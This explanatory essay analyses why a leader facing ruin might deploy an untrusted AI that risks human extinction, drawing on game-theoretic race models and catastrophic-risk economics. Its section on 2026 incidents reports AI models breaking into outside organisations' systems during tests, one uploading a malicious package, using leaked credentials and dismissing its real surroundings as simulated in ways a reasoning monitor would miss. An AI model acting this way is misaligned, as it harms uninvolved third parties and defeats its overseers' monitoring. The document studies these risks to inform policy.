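# When a leader facing ruin risks everyone's future on an untrusted AI

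## A losing leader, an untrusted AI and everyone else

A government that is losing a war may have an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could reverse the war. Nobody, including the people who built the system, can vouch for what it will do. The government's leader has to decide whether to deploy it. A leader who holds back will probably face *ruin*, meaning death, prison, exile or permanent loss of power. If the leader deploys the system, it may or may not win the war. It may also escape human control and harm people who had no part in the conflict, at worst all of them.

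In a December 2025 white paper, a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center reported that governments have begun to build sophisticated AI systems into their military postures, diplomacy and decision-making. As far as the public record shows, though, no leader has staked a war on an AI system that might destroy humanity. Researchers therefore have to rely on formal models, historical analogies, experiments on present-day AI systems, and argument.

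This running example uses invented numbers. Without the AI, the leader has a 10% chance of surviving in power and a 90% chance of ordinary defeat, in which the enemy wins and the leader falls but the losing country and most of its people survive. With the AI, the leader has a 40% chance of surviving in power, a 50% chance of ordinary defeat, and a 10% chance of causing the extinction of all 8 billion people. The example assumes there is no chance of extinction without the AI, which ignores nuclear escalation and other risks. The 10% chance of extinction is not an estimate for any real system. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that chance, so a real leader would have to guess it.

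The AI quadruples the leader's chance of staying in power. A farmer in a neutral country gains nothing from that and takes on a one-in-ten chance of dying. The leader's *private loss* (what the leader stands to lose) is therefore very different from the *collective loss* (what everyone together stands to lose), and the difference can be calculated.

### Why a losing leader gambles

Political scientists say a leader is *gambling for resurrection* when the leader takes a long-odds risk because the likely alternative is ruin anyway. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced this to citizens knowing much less about a foreign war than their head of state does. Citizens cannot tell whether a decision was sound when it was made, so they dismiss leaders whose wars go badly. The threat of dismissal discourages military adventures, but it also gives a leader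 who is already losing a reason to fight on, even when a well-informed public would want to stop. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, examined what happens to leaders after a defeat. Leaders of "mixed" regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it, are likely to suffer exile, prison or death as well as losing office, whether they lose moderately or disastrously. They therefore gain nothing by accepting a moderate defeat. Wars with a losing mixed regime last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides. The temptation is weaker in other regimes. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, expects democracies to withdraw quickly from wars they are not winning, and autocracies to do the same for fear of their internal enemies.

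### Smoke, explosions and extinction

Economists use the word *externality* for a cost that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. The usual example is factory smoke. The owner pays for the coal and wages and collects the revenue, while the neighbours get soot on their washing and in their lungs. Because the owner doesn't pay for this damage, the factory puts out more soot than it otherwise would. The neighbours can see the smoke, trace it to a chimney, and go to court or press for a tax.

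Now suppose the factory is clean but has a 1% chance each year of exploding. In most years the neighbours have no injury to take to court, and the owner can point to a spotless record despite the danger. This is a *risk externality*, a chance of harm that one actor imposes on others and has no incentive to take into account. The losing leader creates one too. In the running example, there is a nine in ten chance that the AI does not kill everyone, and in that case a leader still in power after the war would look vindicated.

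In the tenth case, the victims, the courts and the culprit are all gone. Most remedies for ordinary externalities would therefore fail, because they work by being applied after the harm or by people expecting that they will be. Unlike a factory owner who can live upwind of the pollution, the leader would die with everyone else and so has some reason to avoid the disaster, but that reason carries little weight for someone who expects to lose life or liberty anyway. The *third parties*, meaning all who bear the risk without being party to the conflict, may have everything to lose. They include neutral states and people not yet born, who cannot protest.

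### What makes an AI untrusted

An *untrusted AI* here means a capable AI system whose goals and obedience its user has not been able to verify. It may be entirely obedient, or it may be *misaligned*, which means that it pursues goals its users did not intend and would reject. The user cannot tell which in advance. Testing reduces this uncertainty but cannot remove it, because a system can behave well in every situation its developers tried and badly in one they did not think of, and a war is likely to produce many situations they did not think of.

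A failure can be anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity, and writers on AI have used the phrase "loss of control" for most of that range. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to put the range in order. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then distinguished three grades:

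- *Deviation* is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. An AI system that deletes a company's database against instructions is an example. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold the group adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is hard, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. One illustration is an AI system that escalates a conflict into mutual bombing: the devastation is terrible, but in most cases it stays within a region.
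- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct. The other four scenarios belong here.

The grades are useful, but the measurement behind them is rough. The group meant to rate each scenario separately for severity and for persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but used the same cost estimate for both, so the two ratings cannot vary independently. They also left out human disempowerment, a future in which people live on but never regain control over the AI systems that run things. From here on, *catastrophe* means the permanent loss of human control to a misaligned AI, which includes both that future and extinction. For simplicity, the running example considers only extinction, which is plainly Strict, and leaves out Bounded outcomes, though a real deployment would probably carry a fair chance of those too.

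Stix and colleagues point out that strict loss of control may begin in a single country but reaches every country. How far a failure spreads depends largely on what the user has given the system access to. They recommend keeping AI systems out of some high-stakes settings and, elsewhere, giving a system only the access and permissions its task needs. A leader who wants an AI to turn a war around is under pressure to do the opposite, because the system will need access to enemy networks, perhaps to weapons, and enough freedom to act faster than a human staff can approve its steps. Military and civilian users in many countries rely on the same software and the same internet, so a system that gets loose in an enemy's computers could easily spread to everyone else's.

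### Four incidents in 2026

Recent evidence shows both the unreliability and the spread on a small scale. On July 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September it added a fourth incident and published an assessment of what had gone wrong. All four happened in exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

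In the worst case, a model named Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran the episode from various points and made that evidence clearer, the model's conduct hardly changed. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. In a simulated replica, it took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

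Anthropic judged the conduct reckless and the reasoning biased towards finishing the task. It did not find goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordination with other AI agents, or any attempt to hide what the models had done. The models did not clearly disobey either, since none of the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. The incidents are therefore far from an AI turning on its makers, and they do not support any particular figure, such as the 10% in the running example. They do show that a capable model can do serious things its users never intended, to people its users had never heard of, while still working on the task they set. These incidents are not isolated. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case from the UK AI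 Security Institute, whose testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack and the safeguards that the testers had switched off would be running. A government trying to reverse a war might well order cyberattacks and switch the safeguards off. It would also struggle to verify that the model was safe. Anthropic built these models and could inspect them as closely as anyone, yet its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. One of its newer monitoring tools, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a system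 will behave in use is an open research problem, and a ministry with a few weeks left before the front collapses is unlikely to test a model any better.

### The leader's ruin and the nation's ruin

A leader's fate in war can be very different from the country's, and the gambling models depend on that difference. In the model in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008), the leader cares only about keeping office, valued at 1, with removal valued at 0, while the public cares about the outcome of the war. Unlike Downs and Rocke's model, this one assumes that everyone is fully informed, but supporters cannot credibly promise to keep a leader who does badly. When the war is going badly enough, each small improvement in the outcome adds more than the last to the leader's chance of keeping office, so the leader prefers a gamble with widely spread results to getting their average for certain.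 The gamble need not improve the country's prospects on average, as long as it makes a good enough result possible.

The historical case is Germany's decision of January 9, 1917 to let its submarines attack shipping without restriction. By then German leaders doubted that they could win by ordinary means. They also believed that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, because they were unwilling to grant a restless working class political reform and had only the spoils of war to offer instead. British leaders, by contrast, could widen the right to vote, and did. Britain's terms added to the threat to Germany's ruling elite. Prime Minister Lloyd George wanted the "Prussian military caste" gone, which endangered the elite far more directly than Germans at large.

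Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had long resisted the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. When he asked where the country would stand if the admirals were wrong, they replied that without the submarines it would be exhausted and begging for peace by autumn. The day before the decision, Field Marshal Hindenburg noted that the commanders were counting on war with America. Within weeks, while the United States was still neutral, German submarines had sunk several American ships and killed American passengers on other ships. By April the United States was moving to enter the war.

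Goemans and Fey chose this case deliberately and say that it cannot replace a test on many wars. Still, it shows Germany's elite raising the stakes for the whole country, and killing citizens of a neutral one, to avoid a settlement that the country could have survived but the elite believed they could not. The case differs from the AI one in an important way, because the neutral country was able to retaliate.

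Sometimes defeat would ruin both the leader and the nation. If an enemy intends to massacre or enslave the population, a leader who fights for personal survival is also fighting for everyone at home. The leader may have the same incentives whether or not the nation is at risk, but the available justifications differ. The philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", for instance, concerns threats to a whole people and does not apply to a ruler who merely fears prison. In the running example, ordinary defeat ruins the leader but leaves the nation standing, so the leader could not truthfully claim to be fighting for national survival.

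## What the leader can lose and what everyone can lose

In the running example, a leader who cares only about staying in power can score that outcome as 1 and ordinary defeat, which means ruin, as 0. Extinction also scores 0, because a ruined leader has nothing more to lose.

| Outcome | Chance without the AI | Chance with the AI | Score for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in power | 10% | 40% | 1 |
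| Ordinary defeat | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Extinction | 0% | 10% | 0 |

The leader values each option by multiplying each outcome's score by its chance and adding up the results. Holding back is worth 0.1 and deploying the AI is worth 0.4, so the leader deploys it. The chance of extinction makes no difference because extinction scores zero, the same as ordinary defeat. If the AI had a 60% chance of killing everyone and no chance of ending in ordinary defeat, deploying it would still be worth 0.4.

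The same leader would accept far worse odds. Suppose the only AI available offered an 11% chance of survival in power and an 89% chance of extinction. The leader would still deploy it, because deploying would be worth 0.11 to them and holding back only 0.10. Shareholders with limited liability are in a milder version of this position, because their losses are also capped.

For everyone else, the chance of extinction matters a great deal. In the running example it is 10 per cent, which means 800 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. This is an average, since either all 8 billion people die from extinction or none do. The AI adds 30 percentage points to the leader's chance of staying in power, so there are about 27 million expected deaths for each point gained.

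### The leader would die too

Extinction would kill the leader along with everyone else, so it may seem wrong to call it an externality. A deposed leader may still live comfortably abroad, and extinction would take that away.

To allow for this, we can value ruin at some amount r between 0 and 1 and keep extinction at 0. Holding back is now worth 0.1 + 0.9r, and deploying the AI is worth 0.4 + 0.5r, so the leader still deploys it whenever r is below 0.75. A leader who thinks life after defeat is 70% as good as life in power would therefore take a 10% chance of dying with the rest of humanity. Fear of death does rule out extreme gambles such as the 89% one, which the leader turns down once r is above about 0.01.

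The leader's death would be one of 8 billion. A driver who speeds through a crowded market is also in danger, but what the driver can lose does not include the shoppers' lives.

### How much the leader has to care about humanity

Real leaders usually care about something besides themselves. Suppose that ruin scores 0 again but extinction now scores −K, where K is how bad extinction is for the leader, measured in units of the leader's own survival in power. Deploying the AI is then worth 0.4 − 0.1K, and holding back is still worth 0.1, so the leader holds back only if K exceeds 3. A leader who thought the end of humanity was twice as bad as personal ruin would still deploy the AI.

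If the chance of extinction is 1% and the chance of survival in power is still 40%, K has to exceed 30. In general, K has to exceed the improvement in the leader's chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction.

| Chance of extinction | K needed to refuse | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 3 | 800 million |
| 1% | more than 30 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | more than 300 | 8 million |
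| 1 in a million | more than 300,000 | 8,000 |

Refusing a smaller risk takes more concern. Whether these values of K are high or low depends on how people value large numbers of lives. A leader who valued each stranger's life as highly as their own survival in power would have a K of about 8 billion and would refuse every gamble in the table. By that standard a K of 3 is tiny, since it treats about 2.7 billion strangers as equal to one leader. But few people's concern for others grows in proportion to their number, and a K of 30 may be a lot to ask of a person with ordinary feelings. Refusing the 89% gamble takes very little concern, a K of only 0.02.

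AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people who value humanity's survival may still find such risks worth taking. In one example, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built or call the project off, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their career, which calling off the project would badly damage. Even if they valued it ten times as much, a 1% risk to it would weigh only as much as a tenth of their career, so they deploy the model. In another example, a person believes that AI systems such as AI lawyers are slowly disempowering humanity, but still uses an AI lawyer for $100 instead of a human one for $10,000 because one client's choice adds so little to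 the problem.

Grace reasons from incentives, without a survey or experiment to support the examples, though the reasoning fits the familiar fact, cited by AI Impacts, that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Grace expects the harm to be easier to discount because it may be decades away and each person contributes only a little. It should be harder to discount for a losing leader who deploys an AI to win a war, since that leader might cause the catastrophe within weeks and would have given the order. But the leader also stands to lose life or liberty by holding back, which is a stronger motive for taking the risk than avoiding a legal bill. Grace adds that the risk seems even more worth taking to someone who expects others to take it anyway.

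### What "unbounded" means

A leader can personally lose at most their job, their liberty and their life. People sometimes call the collective loss "unbounded", but they can mean different things by the word.

Calling a loss "unlimited" can mean that the harm has no natural stopping point. A flood stops at high ground and most wars stay within a region, but a misaligned AI that nobody can contain could go on doing damage until it had reached everyone. "Unlimited" can also mean that recovery is impossible. Europe rebuilt its cities after 1945, but nobody would be left to rebuild after extinction. A catastrophe can fit both descriptions without the loss being infinite. If all 8 billion people died, there would be no recovery, but the number of deaths entered in a calculation would still be finite.

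Treating extinction as infinitely bad is also a poor guide to decisions. Any chance of extinction, however small, would outweigh every ordinary benefit and harm. In a war between nuclear powers, holding back also carries some chance of extinction, so both options would be infinitely bad and the calculation could not rank them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Infinite losses can nevertheless arise from fairly ordinary economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, studied how much present consumption a society should give up to secure one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra unit is worth far more to a starving society than to a rich one. To value it in advance, an economist multiplies its worth in each possible future by the probability of that future and adds up the results.

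If the economist knows how widely the possible futures vary, the sum is usually finite. With a bell curve, for instance, the probability of a disaster falls so quickly with its severity that the very worst cases add little to the sum. But the economist has to estimate the spread from limited data, and it could be much wider than the estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a distribution with a "fat tail", in which extreme disasters are still unlikely, but much more likely than under the bell curve.

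Let s be the scale of the disaster, n the number of observations and k the strength of researchers' prior knowledge. The probability of a disaster of scale s shrinks roughly like 1/s^(n+k), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with s. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of s, so for any finite amount of data, the worst futures make the expected value of that extra unit infinite.

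Weitzman keeps the sum from becoming infinite by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The height of the floor depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. According to the *dismal theorem*, the value of securing future consumption rises without limit as this amount rises. If the society values its survival at 100 times annual consumption per person, which is about the conventional figure for a single human life, the floor is 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The floor makes the sum finite, but the result depends on which figure the economist chooses, and nobody knows the right one for a civilisation.

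Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem holds only under two special conditions, so a fat tail is not enough by itself. Zero consumption has to be infinitely bad, and the probability of getting close to it has to fall too slowly to offset that badness. Nordhaus also finds the assumption of infinite badness unrealistic. A society that accepted that assumption would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form of the theorem. Dethier, a philosopher of science, thinks the two economists disagree less about the evidence than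 about which possibilities should count in political decisions.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, but he considers climate change more pressing and does not examine the computer case. His comparisons with other dangers suggest how to examine it. He worries less about asteroids because astronomers know much about their orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection. Nobody has a comparable record for an untrusted AI in a war, or a well-tested theory of how it will behave. A leader's advisers could therefore estimate the chance of extinction at one in a million and have little idea whether they were right.

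### Tiny chances of vast harm

Philosophers have found a related problem that does not depend on fat tails or economics. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

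Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something big enough. It may be *timid*, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. Or it may be *non-transitive*, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

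The same problem arises for harms. A reckless view would accept the certainty of terrible suffering to avoid a tiny chance of something sufficiently worse. A timid view would choose a disaster of any size over a much smaller one that was slightly more likely. Anyone who avoids recklessness by limiting how bad things can get ends up with the timid view, which Beckstead and Thomas find particularly hard to defend for harms. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that tiny chances of vast stakes can decide a choice, arguing that the alternatives are worse. One of them is that the ranking of two present options could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

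In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström applies this debate to the release of new AI models. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but would not rule out the risk because of it alone, since it comes from multiplying a very small number by a very large one. He would not object to a risk of one in 10^30, because crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time, because after 35 separate decisions that each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

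These puzzles arise from tiny probabilities, so they have little bearing on the running example, in which the leader takes a 10% chance of killing everyone. Even for very small risks, the puzzles matter much less if the calculation covers only people now alive, because the harm then has a limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, for example, amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death. The puzzles apply in full if the calculation includes enormous numbers of future people.

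### What a finite loss is worth avoiding

The gap between the private and the collective loss is large even when both are finite. If keeping the leader in power did as much good as saving a million lives, which is a generous assumption, then raising the chance of it by 30 percentage points would be worth 300,000 lives. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. That chance would have to fall to about one in 27,000 for the benefit to balance the expected deaths. A leader who counts only survival in power would accept any chance of extinction up to 60% for the same improvement.

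Economists reach similar conclusions with the methods governments already use to decide whether a road barrier is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $85,000).

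How much a society should spend depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main case, Jones assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if society also cares about one future generation as large as the present population.

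Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk between 0 and 2%, along with the other main assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. Jones has since summarized the result as spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

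These figures depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, above all the size of the risk and how far money can reduce it. They also rest on what Americans would pay for safety, and people in poorer countries could not pay as much. Here they mainly show what avoiding the risk is worth to the people who bear it, even if those people are entirely selfish. In Jones's model, one representative person both pays for safety and faces the danger, so the private and collective losses are the same. But the losing leader decides for 8 billion people and has no reason to count what they would pay. If the sums rose in proportion to the risk, a 10% risk would cost each American $1 million, nearly 12 years of average output. Most people could not pay that much, so the figure is only a rough guide. Jones sees a similar gap in the AI industry, where the laboratories' decisions have "huge externalities"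 for everyone else.

### What outsiders might gain

Third parties can lose from the gamble, but they might also benefit if the AI turns out to be safe, perhaps because it shortens the war or eventually cures diseases. For a farmer in a neutral country who expects to live another 40 years, a 10% chance of immediate death means losing four years on average. The farmer would break even if the AI added about four and a half years of life in the other 90% of cases.

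Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks the gains could be far greater than that. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, still well above the running example's 10%. Jones had earlier found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended that work and showed that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

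Bostrom counts only people now alive and describes the comparison as a very simple model. Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) is that people do not want what the model maximises. Häggström guesses that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing them in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out consent. A more basic difficulty in the losing leader's case is that a system chosen to break an enemy's defences may do nothing for medicine. Even if it could help, a leader who had just won a war with it might keep the benefits at home.

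Still, the AI could bring outsiders large gains, so the externality can be positive or negative. If the AI would probably do outsiders a great deal of good, a leader who ignored them might be too cautious. We can't tell from the leader's decision which case applies, because the leader has no incentive to count the farmer's gains or losses.

The two also differ over timing. Bostrom finds that if waiting can make the AI safer, a delay is often best, typically of a few years at most. In the simple model, the farmer's yearly risk of death is about 2.5%, so waiting a year would lengthen the farmer's expected life if it cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 7%. But a leader who expects to lose the war within the year gains nothing from an AI that becomes safe after the defeat.

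## Why a catastrophe shared with rivals may not deter anyone

So far we have assumed that only the losing leader could deploy a dangerous AI, but the enemy may have AI systems too. Defenders of rapid AI development often argue that "if we don't build it, then they will", which a philosophy teacher disputes in the essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race, the prospect of a large catastrophe restrains neither side, even though both would suffer it.

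### How the catastrophe cancels

Tan models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The game ends as soon as one of them deploys. That state is the *first mover* and the other is the *follower*. The first mover pays a cost I to deploy. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. Their expected payoffs are:

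- First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A misaligned AGI harms the follower as much as the state that deployed it, so the expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs. This loss cancels when a state compares the two payoffs to decide whether to go first. If the follower's share S is less than half, the state deploys whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). D is not in that formula, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

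As an invented example, suppose deploying costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize (S = 0). A state in the race deploys once the prize is worth more than 10/0.8, or 12.5. An actor with no rival compares deploying with doing nothing, so it also counts its own expected loss of 20 and waits until the prize is worth 30/0.8, or 37.5. A planner acting for both states counts that loss for each of them and waits until the prize is worth 50/0.8, or 62.5.

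Tan's planner ignores everyone outside the race. If eight outsiders would also lose 100 each and gain nothing from the prize, a planner acting for all ten parties would wait until the prize was worth 262.5. This extension is not Tan's, but it uses the same arithmetic, in which each party the planner counts adds 25 to the threshold.

| Who decides | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 300 |
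|---|---|---|
| A state racing a rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A lone actor counting its own loss | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| A planner for both states | 62.5 | 162.5 |
| A planner for both states and eight outsiders | 262.5 | 762.5 |

Tan calls the range of prizes between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". At a prize of 20, for example, the first mover expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both states would prefer that nobody deploy, which would leave each with 0, but each deploys anyway because losing 14 is better than losing 20.

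The region widens as D grows, which means that more of the deployments that would happen anyway are bad bargains for the states that make them. A worse catastrophe does not cause more deployments, since the racing threshold stays at 12.5.

The *probability* of a catastrophe, unlike its size, still matters, because a state wins no prize if its AI fails. If the chance that the system is safe falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the racing threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. This weakens Tan's conclusion that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race. Tan supposes that such a disaster would convince states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but it could also convince them that one is more likely.

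The result also holds with more than two states because, as Tan notes, D cancels between any pair of rivals. Tan leaves unequal losses to later work, but they should not matter either, because each state compares only its own two payoffs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result with a separate model of competing firms. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

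### What if the enemy would hold back?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if a state waits, the other side will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. If the other side would not deploy, the state survives by waiting and is in the lone actor's position, with a threshold of 37.5. Tan derives the same formula for a nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate and is safe as long as neither attacks. In that standoff, a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive.

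Many real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the enemy would deploy an equally dangerous system with probability q. A state that waits still faces an expected loss of 20q, so only the remaining 20(1 − q) counts against deploying. If q is 0.5, the threshold is 25.

An enemy that is winning a war by ordinary means has little reason to deploy an untrusted AI. If it would not deploy one, the losing state creates a risk that would otherwise not exist, and the two sides' risks do not cancel. In the running example, if the enemy would certainly have deployed an equally dangerous system, the farmer in a neutral country faces the 10% risk of extinction whatever the leader does. If the chance of the enemy deploying one was 50%, the leader's decision adds five percentage points to the risk, or 400 million expected deaths. If the enemy would not have deployed one, the decision adds the full ten points.

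Deploying first could also be more dangerous than it is in Tan's model, because in a war it might provoke the enemy to deploy too. In the model, the first deployment ends the game, so there is never a second. If each system had an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, two deployments together would carry a 19% chance. A leader who says the enemy would have deployed anyway is therefore making a factual claim, and has an obvious motive to believe it.

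The leader in the running example also ignores extinction for a different reason from Tan's states. The states count their own losses in full, but expect to face the same danger whatever they do. The leader, for whom extinction is no worse than ruin, would deploy the AI even if the enemy were certain to hold back. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* conflates these two reasons in its plain-language version of the argument, where states race because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a probable catastrophe. Tan's equations don't depend on that premise. With S = 0, a follower whose rival succeeds gets 0, much better than the −100 of a catastrophe.

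### The side that is falling behind

One side's AI may be safer than the other's, and the two sides may disagree about which. A state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's will think that deploying first protects everyone. D then comes back into the calculation as a reason to deploy. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities. If a state thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the premium is 10. That offsets the whole downside of deploying, so the state would deploy even for no prize.

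Tan also considers a state that has fallen behind, which is closer to the losing leader's position. If inspectors can verify each side's progress while both are far from a usable system, Tan expects verification to calm the race, because neither side has to fear a surprise. Near the end, verification could intensify the race, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unfinished and unsafe system "in self-defense", to avoid losing everything.

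Tan argues this in words, without new equations, and the cancellation alone does not support it. The laggard's unfinished system is presumably more dangerous than the rival's nearly finished one. Suppose the laggard's is safe with probability 0.3 and the rival's with probability 0.8. Deploying the worse system adds 50 to the laggard's expected loss. By the formula for the saviour premium, now working in reverse, a laggard that cared about its own survival would deploy only for a very large prize, above 200. But if its ruler thought extinction no worse than defeat, the extra 50 would not count, and the ruler would deploy for any prize above about 33. Shared risk therefore produces the early deployment that Tan fears only if the ruler is also facing ruin or has too much faith in the AI.

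Tan proposes collateral that a state would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system, and a guaranteed share of the prize for the follower. In the example with equally safe systems, a 40% share would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level a planner for both states would choose. In a war, the nearest equivalent would be a believable promise of tolerable peace terms for the losing side.

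### When rivals can see each other stop

Tan's states have no way to stop together. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too.

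Some heads of AI companies describe their position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and then work out what such an agreement would need. Their model has two firms, which could also represent states. Each firm advances its technology at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but it also creates a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

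If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which going further is no longer worth the risk, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too, having no reason to carry on alone. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that waits can only expect its rival to deploy. Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and sometimes further.

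Stopping is riskier when the rival is slow to notice, because until then the rival keeps moving ahead and the danger of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone. But the delay may have to be very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the average delay must be more than 15 times the average time until disaster would strike if the firms kept racing. Even then, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

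Mistrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If each firm thinks the other is very likely to be crazy, neither stops, and disaster is certain in every equilibrium. With somewhat more trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. As trust rises further, two rational firms become more likely to stop.

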